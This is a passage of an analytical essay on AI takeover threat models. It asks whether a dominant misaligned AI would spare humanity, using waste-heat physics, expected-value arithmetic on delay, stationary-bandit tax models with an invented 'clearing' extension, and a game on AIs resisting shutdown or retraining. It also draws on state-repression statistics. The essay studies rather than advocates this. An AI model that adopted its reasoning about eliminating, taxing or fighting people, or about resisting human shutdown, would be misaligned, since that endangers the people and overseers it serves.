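Factories on the Earth's surface could make the planet unlivable before any swarm existed, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a simple formula:

Δ*T* / *T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1

*T*₀ is the planet's average surface temperature without the extra heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C), and Δ*T* is the warming. *S* is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the fraction of it the Earth reflects, about 0.3. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, only about 0.04 watts today.

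A warming of 6 degrees, which might be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity, would take about 20 watts of heat per square metre, which is 500 times today's figure, or nine doublings. Ten doublings would warm the planet by 12 degrees and make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. Twelve would warm it by 42 degrees, and it could then start to lose its liquid water. Solar panels on the ground would heat the planet less than other power sources, but even perfectly black ones would delay these thresholds by less than two doublings.

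Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year in the industrial era. At that rate, it would take more than three centuries to double nine times, which would warm the Earth by about 6 degrees. An AI economy could grow much faster. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, a physicist estimated that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double roughly every year. If its energy use doubled as fast, the same warming would take about nine years. This could kill everyone even if the AI did not fear people or want anything they had.

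To spare humanity, the AI could move its heavy industry into space early, or pause while it built shelters. Either would slow it down, and an AI that wanted to use as much of the universe as possible would lose galaxies by waiting. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the farthest distance that a ship leaving now could ever cover at 16.5 billion light-years, a range that contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) estimates the yearly loss at about one part in five billion.

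One part in five billion a year is 4 galaxies, or about 200 billion stars. The AI would lose more than 6,000 stars for every second it waited, so giving up the light of a single star would be a tiny loss compared with the delay. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, which is the standard view in cosmology but not settled.

### Three ways to spare people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three costs to an AI of sparing humanity. He too thinks delay would be the main cost. The last column of the table converts his estimates into time at Ord's rate of loss.

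| What the AI preserves | What it has to do | Share of all reachable resources it gives up | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Keep its industry from wrecking the planet | Probably less than one billionth | Less than 5 years |
| People, in shelters | Slow its expansion, probably by less than a month | Well under one billionth | A month is one part in 60 billion |
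| People, as computer emulations | Scan their brains and run the copies as software | Perhaps one trillionth | About 2 days |

The two-day figure for emulations looks low, unless the AI could keep expanding at full speed while it collected and scanned 8 billion people. Even for a superintelligence, two days is very little time to do that.

An AI that provided only shelters for humans could boil the oceans and destroy everything living outside the shelters. It would meet the lowest grade of benign behaviour, not killing people, but it would hardly leave them alone. Emulating people might not meet even that grade. Greenblatt counts emulation as death if the person did not agree to it and would still object after thinking it over.

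### Whether a low price is enough

Van Belle was right, then, that keeping people alive would take almost none of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources. Yudkowsky replies, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that the businessman Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and still won't give you $77, which is the same fraction of his fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford the gift, but he would have to want to give it to you. Giving money away at random would hardly improve your chances, because he would run out after about 2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

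Yudkowsky argues that the law of comparative advantage would not protect people who hoped to trade their labor for sunlight. Under this economic theorem, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. He objects that the theorem assumes both parties go on existing. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other party's land. Suppose people could turn a patch of sunlight into goods worth 3 to the AI, while the AI's own machines could turn it into goods worth 1,000. The AI would gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it would gain far more by replacing them. The number of horses fell after the car arrived for much the same reason.

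The best-known reply came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback. He was responding to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that a completely indifferent AI would destroy all life on Earth. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than such a small gain. He therefore thought the important question was whether the AI would have such a preference, which the post hardly discussed.

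Christiano thought an AI would quite likely spend the resources needed to spare humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods that most of their members don't believe in. Humans would also have created the AI, dealt with it and been important actors in its world, and it could come to care slightly about them in many ways. He could imagine the chance that it would spare humanity being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

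Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people, so the two sides agree about the indifferent AI. They also agree that sparing humanity would take only a small share of the AI's resources. Both argue from how humans spend money, but they choose different examples. Arnault doesn't know you, whereas an AI that had learned from people's writing would be very familiar with them. That familiarity makes it more likely that the AI would have some preference about people, but the preference might not be to leave them as they are.

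An AI might also keep people alive because somebody else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that it might later meet aliens who cared about humans, or bargain with civilisations it could never contact, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do in return. It might also suspect that it was living in a simulation whose makers would reward kindness. He expects at least some powerful beings somewhere to care enough to offer something in return, although the AI would have to take such bargains seriously. Soares agrees that an AI might sell its records of people's brains to aliens, but it could store the records and let the people die. Nobody has evidence about what distant civilisations want, so any probability given to these bargains is close to a guess.

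### From slight caring to a slight share

An AI that cared about people a billionth as much as about its other goals might give them a billionth of its resources, depending on how much it valued additional resources when it already had plenty.

Suppose the AI gives people a share *h* of everything and keeps the remaining share, *x* = 1 − *h*, for its other goals. Let *w* be the weight it puts on people, here one billionth. If it has diminishing returns, so that each doubling of a share is worth the same amount, its utility might be

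*U* = ln *x* + *w* ln *h*

The AI does best when shifting a little more of the resources either way would gain it nothing, which happens when 1/*x* = *w*/*h*. People's share is then *h* = *w*/(1 + *w*), almost exactly one billionth. This share is the same however much there is to divide, so an AI with ten times the resources gives people ten times as much.

With linear returns, every unit of resources is worth as much as the one before:

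*U* = *x* + *wh*

Now suppose each unit of resources is worth *w* to the AI if it goes to people and 1 if it goes to anything else. If *w* is below 1, people get nothing, whether *w* is one billionth or 0.99, because the AI always has a better use for the next unit. If *w* is above 1, people are always the best use of the next unit, so they get everything. Soares and Yudkowsky reason this way when they write that an AI would have to prefer keeping people alive to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts.

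Survival doesn't quite fit either formula, since people need a certain minimum and the AI may not care whether they get more. So suppose it places a fixed value on their survival, and saving them would delay its expansion by a year. An AI with diminishing returns would lose one part in five billion of its resources. It will accept this loss if it values their survival even a three-billionth as much as doubling everything it has.

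An AI with linear returns would instead weigh people against the 200 billion stars it would lose by waiting a year. It would wait only if it valued each person at more than 25 stars. For a one-month delay, the threshold would still be about 2 stars per person.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave an example of an AI that cares about people a little. It loses 1 point for each person who dies and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. If all 8 billion people died, it would lose 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars, so it would give up the Sun to save them. The reader expected it to slow its expansion for them too. But at Ord's rate, it would lose more than 6 million points for each second it waited, so it would wait at most about 21 minutes.

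If an AI values each additional star as much as the last, a bigger universe makes things worse for people, because the AI loses more stars with each second of delay. Tipler and Schmidhuber found the abundance of resources in space reassuring, but it is reassuring only if the AI has diminishing returns or a goal it can satisfy. Greenblatt acknowledges the problem in a parenthesis, saying that slight motivation could be enough "depending on the exact preferences of the AI". His argument works only if the AI would give up a billionth of what it had even if that billionth contained many galaxies.

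Yudkowsky thinks that training would probably produce a messy collection of goals, at least one of which could always be furthered with a little more energy. If that goal had linear returns, it could outweigh all the others once the AI had enough resources. But the collection might also contain rules. In the discussion under Soares's post, one commenter argued that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans, but it would avoid trampling the ones it found. It wouldn't break that rule however many stars it could gain, just as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank however safe the robbery was. Neither formula describes an AI that follows rules of this kind, but such an AI may be the most realistic hope for people under an AI that cares about them only slightly.

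### One estimate of the death toll

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that some obstacle would keep a small motive from being enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises this figure, because a stronger motive (perhaps 30 percent likely) would overcome some of the obstacles and some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people.

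| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll | Remains once the AI is secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average | Yes |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths | Yes |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition | No |

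The last column, which is not Greenblatt's, shows how his estimate bears on the claim that a secure AI would be benign. The deaths in the takeover come mostly from the fear motive, since the AI kills to win or to keep its power. The largest share of deaths in his estimate comes from industrial expansion. This is by-product harm, which could continue even after the AI is secure.

The total depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 percent estimate for the first step. The reader who proposed the 1-point AI put the chance that an AI would care even a little at only 10 to 15 percent, counting possible bargains with aliens. Replacing 85 percent with 12 percent gives 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.1, which raises the chance that a small motive is missing or fails from about 30 percent to about 90 percent. Nobody can check either estimate, and people who think hard about the question change their minds. One commenter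 under Soares's post first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then at about a third, and later at perhaps 20 percent.

### When slight caring would fail

Greenblatt's 20 percent covers several ways in which an AI could care slightly about people and let them die anyway. One is that the AI might be impatient. If it values a result 5 percent less for every year it has to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 percent of everything it wants, while a patient AI would lose one part in 60 billion. An AI that cared only slightly about people would not accept the larger loss to spare them. But Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are also less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what they gained would lose its value to them before they could use it, and more likely to accept a deal from humans.

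Several AIs might also race one another. If their economies double every year, one that pauses for a month to build shelters ends up about 6 percent smaller than its rivals. If they all paused, the group would lose almost nothing, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because moving a couple of days faster could win one of them a much larger share. Forethought's interview also covers why competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back growth. AIs in such a race would dominate humans but would not be secure, because they would fear one another, so in this case more security would make humans safer.

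An AI might simply never get round to sparing humanity. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their other work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail people this way. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at small tasks than a human company is.

Caring slightly about people also does little to protect them during the takeover itself. Suppose killing most of humanity would raise the AI's chance of success from 98 to 99 percent. That extra percentage point is worth 10 million times as much to the AI as the billionth of its resources that sparing people would use later. Weaker AIs are more likely to be in this position, because they would have more trouble winning without a massacre. But killing people might backfire, for example by turning useful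 human allies against the AI.

After its victory, the AI might still fear that humans would build a rival, and Soares argues that taking people apart sounds easier than watching them all. Another commenter under his post replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using modest resources compared with the energy that keeps the human alive. Christiano likewise thought even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make people almost harmless with much less than a trillionth of its resources. If Christiano and the commenter are right, a strong AI could become secure without killing anyone, though people would live under permanent guard.

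Finally, an AI could fail to spare humanity by caring about people in the wrong way. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI with a few humanlike values would not care a little about everything humans value. Each small humanlike preference would mix with the AI's other preferences. Many people would like to preserve nature, but given the chance they might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them.

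The pair list many examples, which they do not mean as predictions. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

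Their argument is strongest against the hope that an AI would help people, because helping requires it to understand and want much of what people want. Not killing them requires much less, and in several of the examples people stay alive, even if their lives are bad. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably drop any very specific wish to do something terrible to the people now living, so he attributes only a small part of his estimated death toll to such wishes. Soares, in his reply to Christiano, called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved version of them, which he did not count as survival.

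## Economic models of a ruler whom nobody can punish

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because they were useful. Economists have long studied this kind of restraint in human rulers, and at least one now expects it from a superintelligence. Their models give some support to the view that security makes the strong gentler, because a ruler who expects to stay in power has reason to take less than one who expects to lose it.

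### Bandits who settle down

Warlords ruled much of China in the 1920s and taxed their subjects heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, fought roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits even though his taxes were also a kind of theft. Olson (1993) tried to explain why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*.

A roving bandit takes whatever he can, because the next bandit will take anything he leaves. People then stop producing, and soon there is little left to steal. A *stationary bandit*, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, collects more over the years by taking only part of what people produce, because keeping the rest gives them a reason to go on working. He also gains by preventing murder, because murder deprives him of taxpayers, and by paying for other public goods if they raise output enough.

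Olson, an economist, called a ruler's stake in his subjects' output an *encompassing interest*. A ruler who gets a third of any rise in output will keep spending on public goods as long as each extra dollar raises output by more than three dollars. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not to a wolf.

The ruler still wants as much as he can get. Suppose people produce 100 units when nobody taxes them, and each percentage point of tax lowers output by one unit. A tax of 30 percent brings in 21 units (30 percent of 70), 50 percent brings in 25, and 70 percent brings in 21 again. The ruler chooses 50 percent, which leaves his subjects with 25 units instead of 100. He also keeps finding uses for the money. Olson thought that autocrats burdened their subjects more by pursuing military power, prestige and territory than by building palaces.

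In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), McGuire and Olson proved that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat if its members also earn a living in the market, because high taxes then hurt them too. If they earn a large enough share of all income, they take nothing for themselves. An AI would probably be more like the autocrat, since it could tax people without taxing its own machines.

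Security matters in Olson's theory because it lengthens a ruler's time horizon. A ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. An orchard worth 100 units that pays 10 a year in tax is safe from a ruler who expects to reign for twenty years, but not from one who expects to be gone in five. At the extreme, a ruler with no stake in the future turns back into a roving bandit. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to say "long live the king". Security thus reduces harm that a ruler does for gain rather than from fear. But a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would also have one less reason for restraint, because he would not have to worry that heavy taxes might provoke a revolt.

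The economics blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that Olson treats rulers as if they maximised profits, when real stationary bandits included Stalin and Mao. Olson, however, thought Stalin was remarkably good at extraction, and that Stalinist regimes took a larger share of output for their own purposes than any others had. Subjects fare badly on either view. But the assumption that rulers maximise profits may fit an AI better than a dictator, because an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to waste workers who could help make them.

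### A superintelligence that collects taxes

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies this reasoning to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. As long as governments can punish theft and find doing so worth the expense, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

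Thompson first imagines an AI that is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. This works only if some rival would take less, and Thompson suggests that one might need less zinc or be kinder. The AI dominates people but has to compete for them, so they benefit from its lack of security. Rivalry could also harm people, however, as Christiano fears that AIs would kill them while fighting one another.

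Next, Thompson removes the rivals. People now have nowhere to go, and the AI can tax them or steal everything. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything in the first period, and *s* the smaller amount it can steal in each later period, when people have little reason to produce. Let *T* be what it gets in every period by taxing. If δ is its discount factor, taxing forever is worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ)

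and stealing is worth

*S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is what the AI gains today by stealing instead of taxing. The left side is the discounted value of the output it loses in the next period because people have stopped producing. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, except that *s* is then low because people have left.

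Suppose *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 5. The AI taxes if δ is at least 60/95, or about 0.63. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 145, but at δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 105. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against trying to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals, since a powerful AI that cared only about the near future would be the most likely to plunder.

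Thompson adds that the AI might limit its own power, for example by promising a fixed tax rate, if this encouraged people to produce more. Olson was sceptical of such promises because no judge can hold an absolute ruler to them. He knew of no long unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property and contracts. An AI would at least avoid one of the problems he had in mind, that kings die and may have short-sighted successors.

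In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, because there is no extra zinc to steal. Thompson borrows this idea from a model of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If the zinc is worth 30 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people is worth 20, the AI will pay if it values a later delivery at least two-thirds as much as an immediate one.

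People get higher payoffs in this model than under the tax collector because the AI pays them. It pays them because Thompson allows it to trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but not to force them to work. A dominant AI could presumably force them by withholding food until they delivered the zinc. Thompson considers enslavement in his conclusion, arguing that a patient owner would give its slaves food, medical care and education whenever this raised their output. But human slave owners also valued their slaves' labour, and many still treated them brutally.

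### When the land is worth more without the people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But he assumes that the AI can produce things from the place where people live only through their work. An AI might instead remove the people and use the land, sunlight and minerals itself. Settlers in North America had a similar option, and economists have modelled their choice between raiding Native Americans and making treaties with them.

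The following extension adds this option to Thompson's model. It is not in his paper, and the numbers are invented. Let *C* now stand for the one-off cost of clearing people away, and *R* for what the AI gets from the site in each later period. It pays *C* today and starts collecting *R* in the next period, so clearing is worth

−*C* + δ*R* / (1 − δ)

This is at least as good as taxing when

−*C*(1 − δ) + δ*R* ≥ *T*, or δ ≥ (*T* + *C*) / (*R* + *C*)

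With *T* = 40, *R* = 60 and *C* = 100, the threshold is 140/160 = 0.875, and an AI more patient than that clears people away.

| Discount factor | Value of stealing | Value of taxing | Value of clearing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 80 | −40 | Steals |
| 0.8 | 120 | 200 | 140 | Taxes |
| 0.95 | 195 | 800 | 1,040 | Clears people away |

A moderately patient AI keeps people so that it can go on taxing them, but a very patient one clears them away if the later gains will eventually exceed the one-off cost. Thompson's reason for expecting a superintelligence to be patient is therefore a reason to worry. As δ approaches 1, the one-off cost hardly matters, and the AI clears people away whenever *R* is larger than *T*.

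These numbers may even be too optimistic, because they assume that the AI gains nothing from the clearing itself. If it also seized the 100 units it could have stolen, they would cover the cost of clearing, and clearing would beat taxing at any discount factor (δ) above 0.67. The AI would then tax people only if δ fell between 0.63 and 0.67.

If *T* is larger than *R*, clearing people away isn't worthwhile however patient the AI is, so people are safe as long as *T* stays larger. But the AI can revisit this decision. It could tax people for decades while its machines improved, then clear them away once *R* had risen or *C* had fallen far enough. Olson's rancher would likewise stop watering his cattle if someone offered him more for the land than he could earn from the herd.

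The AI could clear people away without killing them by moving them to a place it had no use for. But an AI that gave no weight to their welfare would do this only if moving them took fewer resources than killing them, or if they would still produce something worth having there.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson offers a partial defence in a footnote, based on comparative advantage. Even if an AI could make zinc better than people, it might leave the work to them because its computing power would be better used for something like interstellar engineering.

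In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain the principle with the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might give people something such as a vaccine formula in return for maintaining its servers, because operating robots would use computing time it could use to find primes.

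Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, say this works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need in order to work, such as computer chips. It would then save chips by hiring people, and could give them energy or medicine in return, which it could easily supply. They think this kind of trade could continue indefinitely, however intelligent the AI became, and could make people very rich. But if the AI is short of energy, which people need to stay alive, it does the work more efficiently itself. It would then, they write, have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The first case may not last, because an AI with enough energy and matter could build more chip factories, after which energy or matter might become its main constraint.

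Even where trade continues, comparative advantage sets no minimum wage. The AI will never pay more for a job than it would lose by doing the job itself. If a robot could do a person's daily work using 5 kilowatt-hours of energy, the AI would pay her at most the equivalent of 5 kilowatt-hours. Feeding her on crops grown under lamps, at the same 1 percent efficiency as before, would take about 240 kilowatt-hours a day, so her wage would buy at most about 2 percent of the food she needs. The AI would gain from hiring her at any wage below 5 kilowatt-hours, but she would starve on that wage. Ordinary farmland could feed her with less electricity, but the AI might want the land.

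Olson similarly observed that early hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Neighbours could remain on their land if nobody else wanted it.

Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to value human work, so it can make *T* greater than zero, but it doesn't make *T* greater than *R*. This was Yudkowsky's point about taking the other party's land. If the AI acted only from self-interest, people would survive only if they were worth more to it than whatever it could build in their place.

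An AI might also need nothing from people and harm them only as a by-product, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people might pay such an AI to stop, and that they would offer more if the harm was worse. But worse harm would not give people anything the AI wanted, and payment could work only if they still had something it could not easily take or make.

### Whether legal rights could keep the peace

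Salib and Goldstein also propose a way to make trade more stable. Today the law treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AI developed goals of its own, the owner would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI would want to prevent this. They describe this conflict as a game in which each side chooses whether to attack, with payoffs in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
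|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The AI's fear motive is that if humans attack, fighting back gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. Its gain motive is that if humans leave it alone, attacking gets it 5,000 instead of 3,000. Making the AI secure removes only the fear motive, so it still attacks.

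Salib and Goldstein would change the game by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They don't expect a peace treaty to work, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They also don't think a promise not to delete AIs would be enough. Keeping it would burden humans and give them little in return, so the AIs would expect them to break it. Ordinary contracts make both sides richer. If each side earns 3 units per contract, it will have earned just over 5,000 after 1,667 contracts, more than it could have gained by attacking.

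They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more contracts were needed, but if the discount factor is too low, no number of contracts is enough. With a discount factor of δ per contract, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. With one contract a day, an agent could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, and with thousands a day it could discount the future much more heavily. Peace therefore depends on how much people and AIs trade compared with what an attack would win.

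As evidence that trade discourages violence, Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each side could still hurt the other.

The argument holds when the gap in power is moderate, which is the case Salib and Goldstein designed it for. They limit it to AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin either way, and accept that a much stronger AI might neither need anything from people nor risk anything by attacking them. They argue that, because of comparative advantage, even some superintelligent AIs could still need something from people. But they say that if human labour lost its value, legal rights would no longer make people safe,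 and the AI would do best by seizing what people had.

A very large gap in power also undermines the contracts. People keep contracts partly because a court can penalize them for breaking one, and no court could penalize a dominant AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would let people switch off a dangerous AI even if it had rights. That could help while people were still able to switch the AI off, but a dominant AI could ignore the law.

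Property law might last longer if there were many AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs ownership of the computing resources they run on, and suggests that they would value property law partly because it protected them from one another. People might then be safe under laws that the AIs maintained for their own protection. This would work only if no AI could defeat all the others and the AIs chose to include humans, when they could just as easily respect one another's property and take ours.

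Salib and Goldstein also mention a possible "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wanted if it took over. In the clearing model, this would raise *C*. If *C* rose from 100 to 500, the AI would clear people away only if its discount factor was at least 0.96, rather than 0.875. But people who controlled such a system would again be a threat to the AI, so it would have a reason to disarm them before it did anything else.

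## Statistical studies of when states kill, repress or seize land

Olson and Thompson assumed that a ruler whom nobody can punish takes whatever is worth taking. Political scientists have data on two centuries of wars, massacres and protests that can help show whether real governments behave this way. In the earlier inequality, a strong party attacks when *G* + *F* > *C* + *R*, where *G* is what it gains from the harm and *F* is the value of removing a threat. To tell these two motives apart, a researcher needs something that raises one without the other. For example, a protest march raises *F* but gives the government nothing to take, while good farmland raises *G* whether or not its owners are dangerous.

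### Repression after protests

Political scientists use *repression* to mean anything a government does to stop people from challenging it, from censorship and curfews to torture and killing. Governments repress more when people challenge them, a pattern Christian Davenport named the "law of coercive responsiveness". Davenport and Loyle reviewed about forty years of statistical research in *The States Must Be Crazy* and concluded that dissent always increased repression. Repression affected dissent much less consistently. Protesters sometimes gave up, sometimes fought harder and sometimes carried on as before. In *Explaining Government Repression in Africa*, Salehyan and Hendrix found that African governments were more likely to use force against events that threatened them more.

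The fear motive predicts all of this, but simple comparisons of protest and repression can mislead. A government that expects trouble can ban meetings and arrest organisers beforehand, so there is repression without protest. Davenport (2015), in *Licensing Repression*, gives the American campaign against communists during the Red Scare as an example. People who expect a beating may also stay at home, so there is neither protest nor repression, even though the government would crush any protest that began.

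Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), tried to avoid this problem by using rainfall data. Rain makes people less likely to join a protest, but a government that wants to stop one presumably does so in any weather. If repression falls when rain keeps protesters at home, the protests were probably causing the repression. They matched daily rainfall to reports of dissent and repression in each African province from 1990 to 2012 and each American state from 1974 to 1995.

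Ritter and Monroe (2024) corrected some errors in their earlier figures. In a simple comparison, each extra act of dissent in Africa was associated with a rise of 0.23 in their measure of repression. When they used rainfall to estimate the effect, the rise was 0.27 in African democracies and 0.30 in the United States. In African non-democracies it was only 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way.

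Autocrats may still fear protest. Ritter and Conrad argue that they usually repress in advance, so the groups that still protest are the most determined. Repression has already failed against these groups, and the government may be as likely to concede as to repress them again. On this account, the law of coercive responsiveness holds only where governments wait for dissent before repressing.

The method assumes that rain has no direct effect on repression, but rain may deter police as well as protesters. In the corrected figures, rain was associated with less dissent in African non-democracies, as the method assumes, but with slightly more in African democracies and the United States. The correction does not explain why, so the results for democracies are less convincing than they appear.

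Some repression has little to do with the size of the threat. Davenport and Loyle studied the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organisation that wanted to secede from the United States. They used the records of fifteen policing organisations from 1968 to 1973 to examine why the authorities kept repressing the group even when it didn't seem to work. They found that the authorities had a long-term plan to eliminate challengers whom officials considered a threat to the political and economic order. Some of the people doing the repressing were also on a crusade against Black radicals, which could continue after any real danger had passed. This is a single case, chosen for its unusually good records, so it can't show how common such crusades are.

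### Leaders who feel safe in office

The claim that security makes rulers benign is about how safe the ruler is, and protests measure that only indirectly. Ritter (2014) tested the claim more directly in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, using data on all states from 1990 to 2004. Leaders who were more secure in office were less likely to use repression, but when they did, they repressed more severely.

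An earlier version of the test, in Ritter (2010), *Conflict Processes and Courts*, rated governments from 0 to 12 for stability, based on their unity, their strength in the legislature and their popular support. The predicted chance of any repression or dissent was nearly 90 percent under the least stable governments and just under 70 percent under the most stable. But the repression was almost 10 percent more severe under the most stable governments, which Ritter compares to the difference between censorship and sending police or soldiers to control crowds.

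Ritter argues that repression uses resources a leader could otherwise use to keep supporters loyal. A secure leader can spare more of them than a vulnerable one, and so can repress more harshly. But because harsh repression takes a lot of resources, the secure leader would prefer to make a deal, and opponents who expect harsh treatment are less likely to start a fight.

The fall in conflict only partly supports the claim that a secure AI would become benign. Some of the fall may come from opponents giving up, since the 90 and 70 percent figures count dissent as well as repression. The stability rating also includes popular support, so some governments may have been rated stable because they had given people little to protest about. The secure leaders in the data also still had to keep supporters happy. An AI that could run everything with its own machines would have no such supporters, and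 repression might use only a trivial share of its resources.

*The Death and Life of State Repression* (Davenport and Appel, 2022) examined long spells of repression between 1976 and 2006 and found that governments rarely changed course unless something disrupted the ruling group. This suggests that having opponents under control is not enough to end repression. A move towards democracy did much to end it, while sanctions, foreign military intervention and public shaming did not. Davenport's earlier study of 137 countries from 1976 to 1996, *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, also found less repression in democracies, but more during the transition to democracy. The two studies disagree about the transition, but in both, people are safer once they can remove their rulers, which they could not do with a dominant AI.

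### Killing civilians to defeat guerrillas

The best-known statistical evidence that governments commit mass murder out of fear comes from wars against guerrillas. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 and found strong evidence that mass killing was often a calculated strategy for defeating major guerrilla insurgencies. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often depend on local civilians for supplies, so a government can weaken them by killing or driving out those civilians.

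Most of these victims were not dangerous themselves, but the government killed them because they might help someone who was. An AI that feared a few engineers could reason the same way about everyone who might hide them, although a very capable AI would be better at finding the engineers.

In *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri studied fear within a single occupation, in Italy between 1943 and 1945. They argue that the occupiers harmed civilians more when the front line was moving, because they were more vulnerable when their supplies were unreliable and they knew less about who was helping the enemy.

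Valentino defines a mass killing as at least 50,000 intentional killings of noncombatants within five years, which leaves out smaller massacres. The counts also depend on incomplete records and change as historians learn more. Valentino and colleagues had found two mass killings in colonial wars after 1945. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, found eight, probably because he could use newer historical work on places such as Indonesia and Madagascar.

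### Killing civilians to take their land

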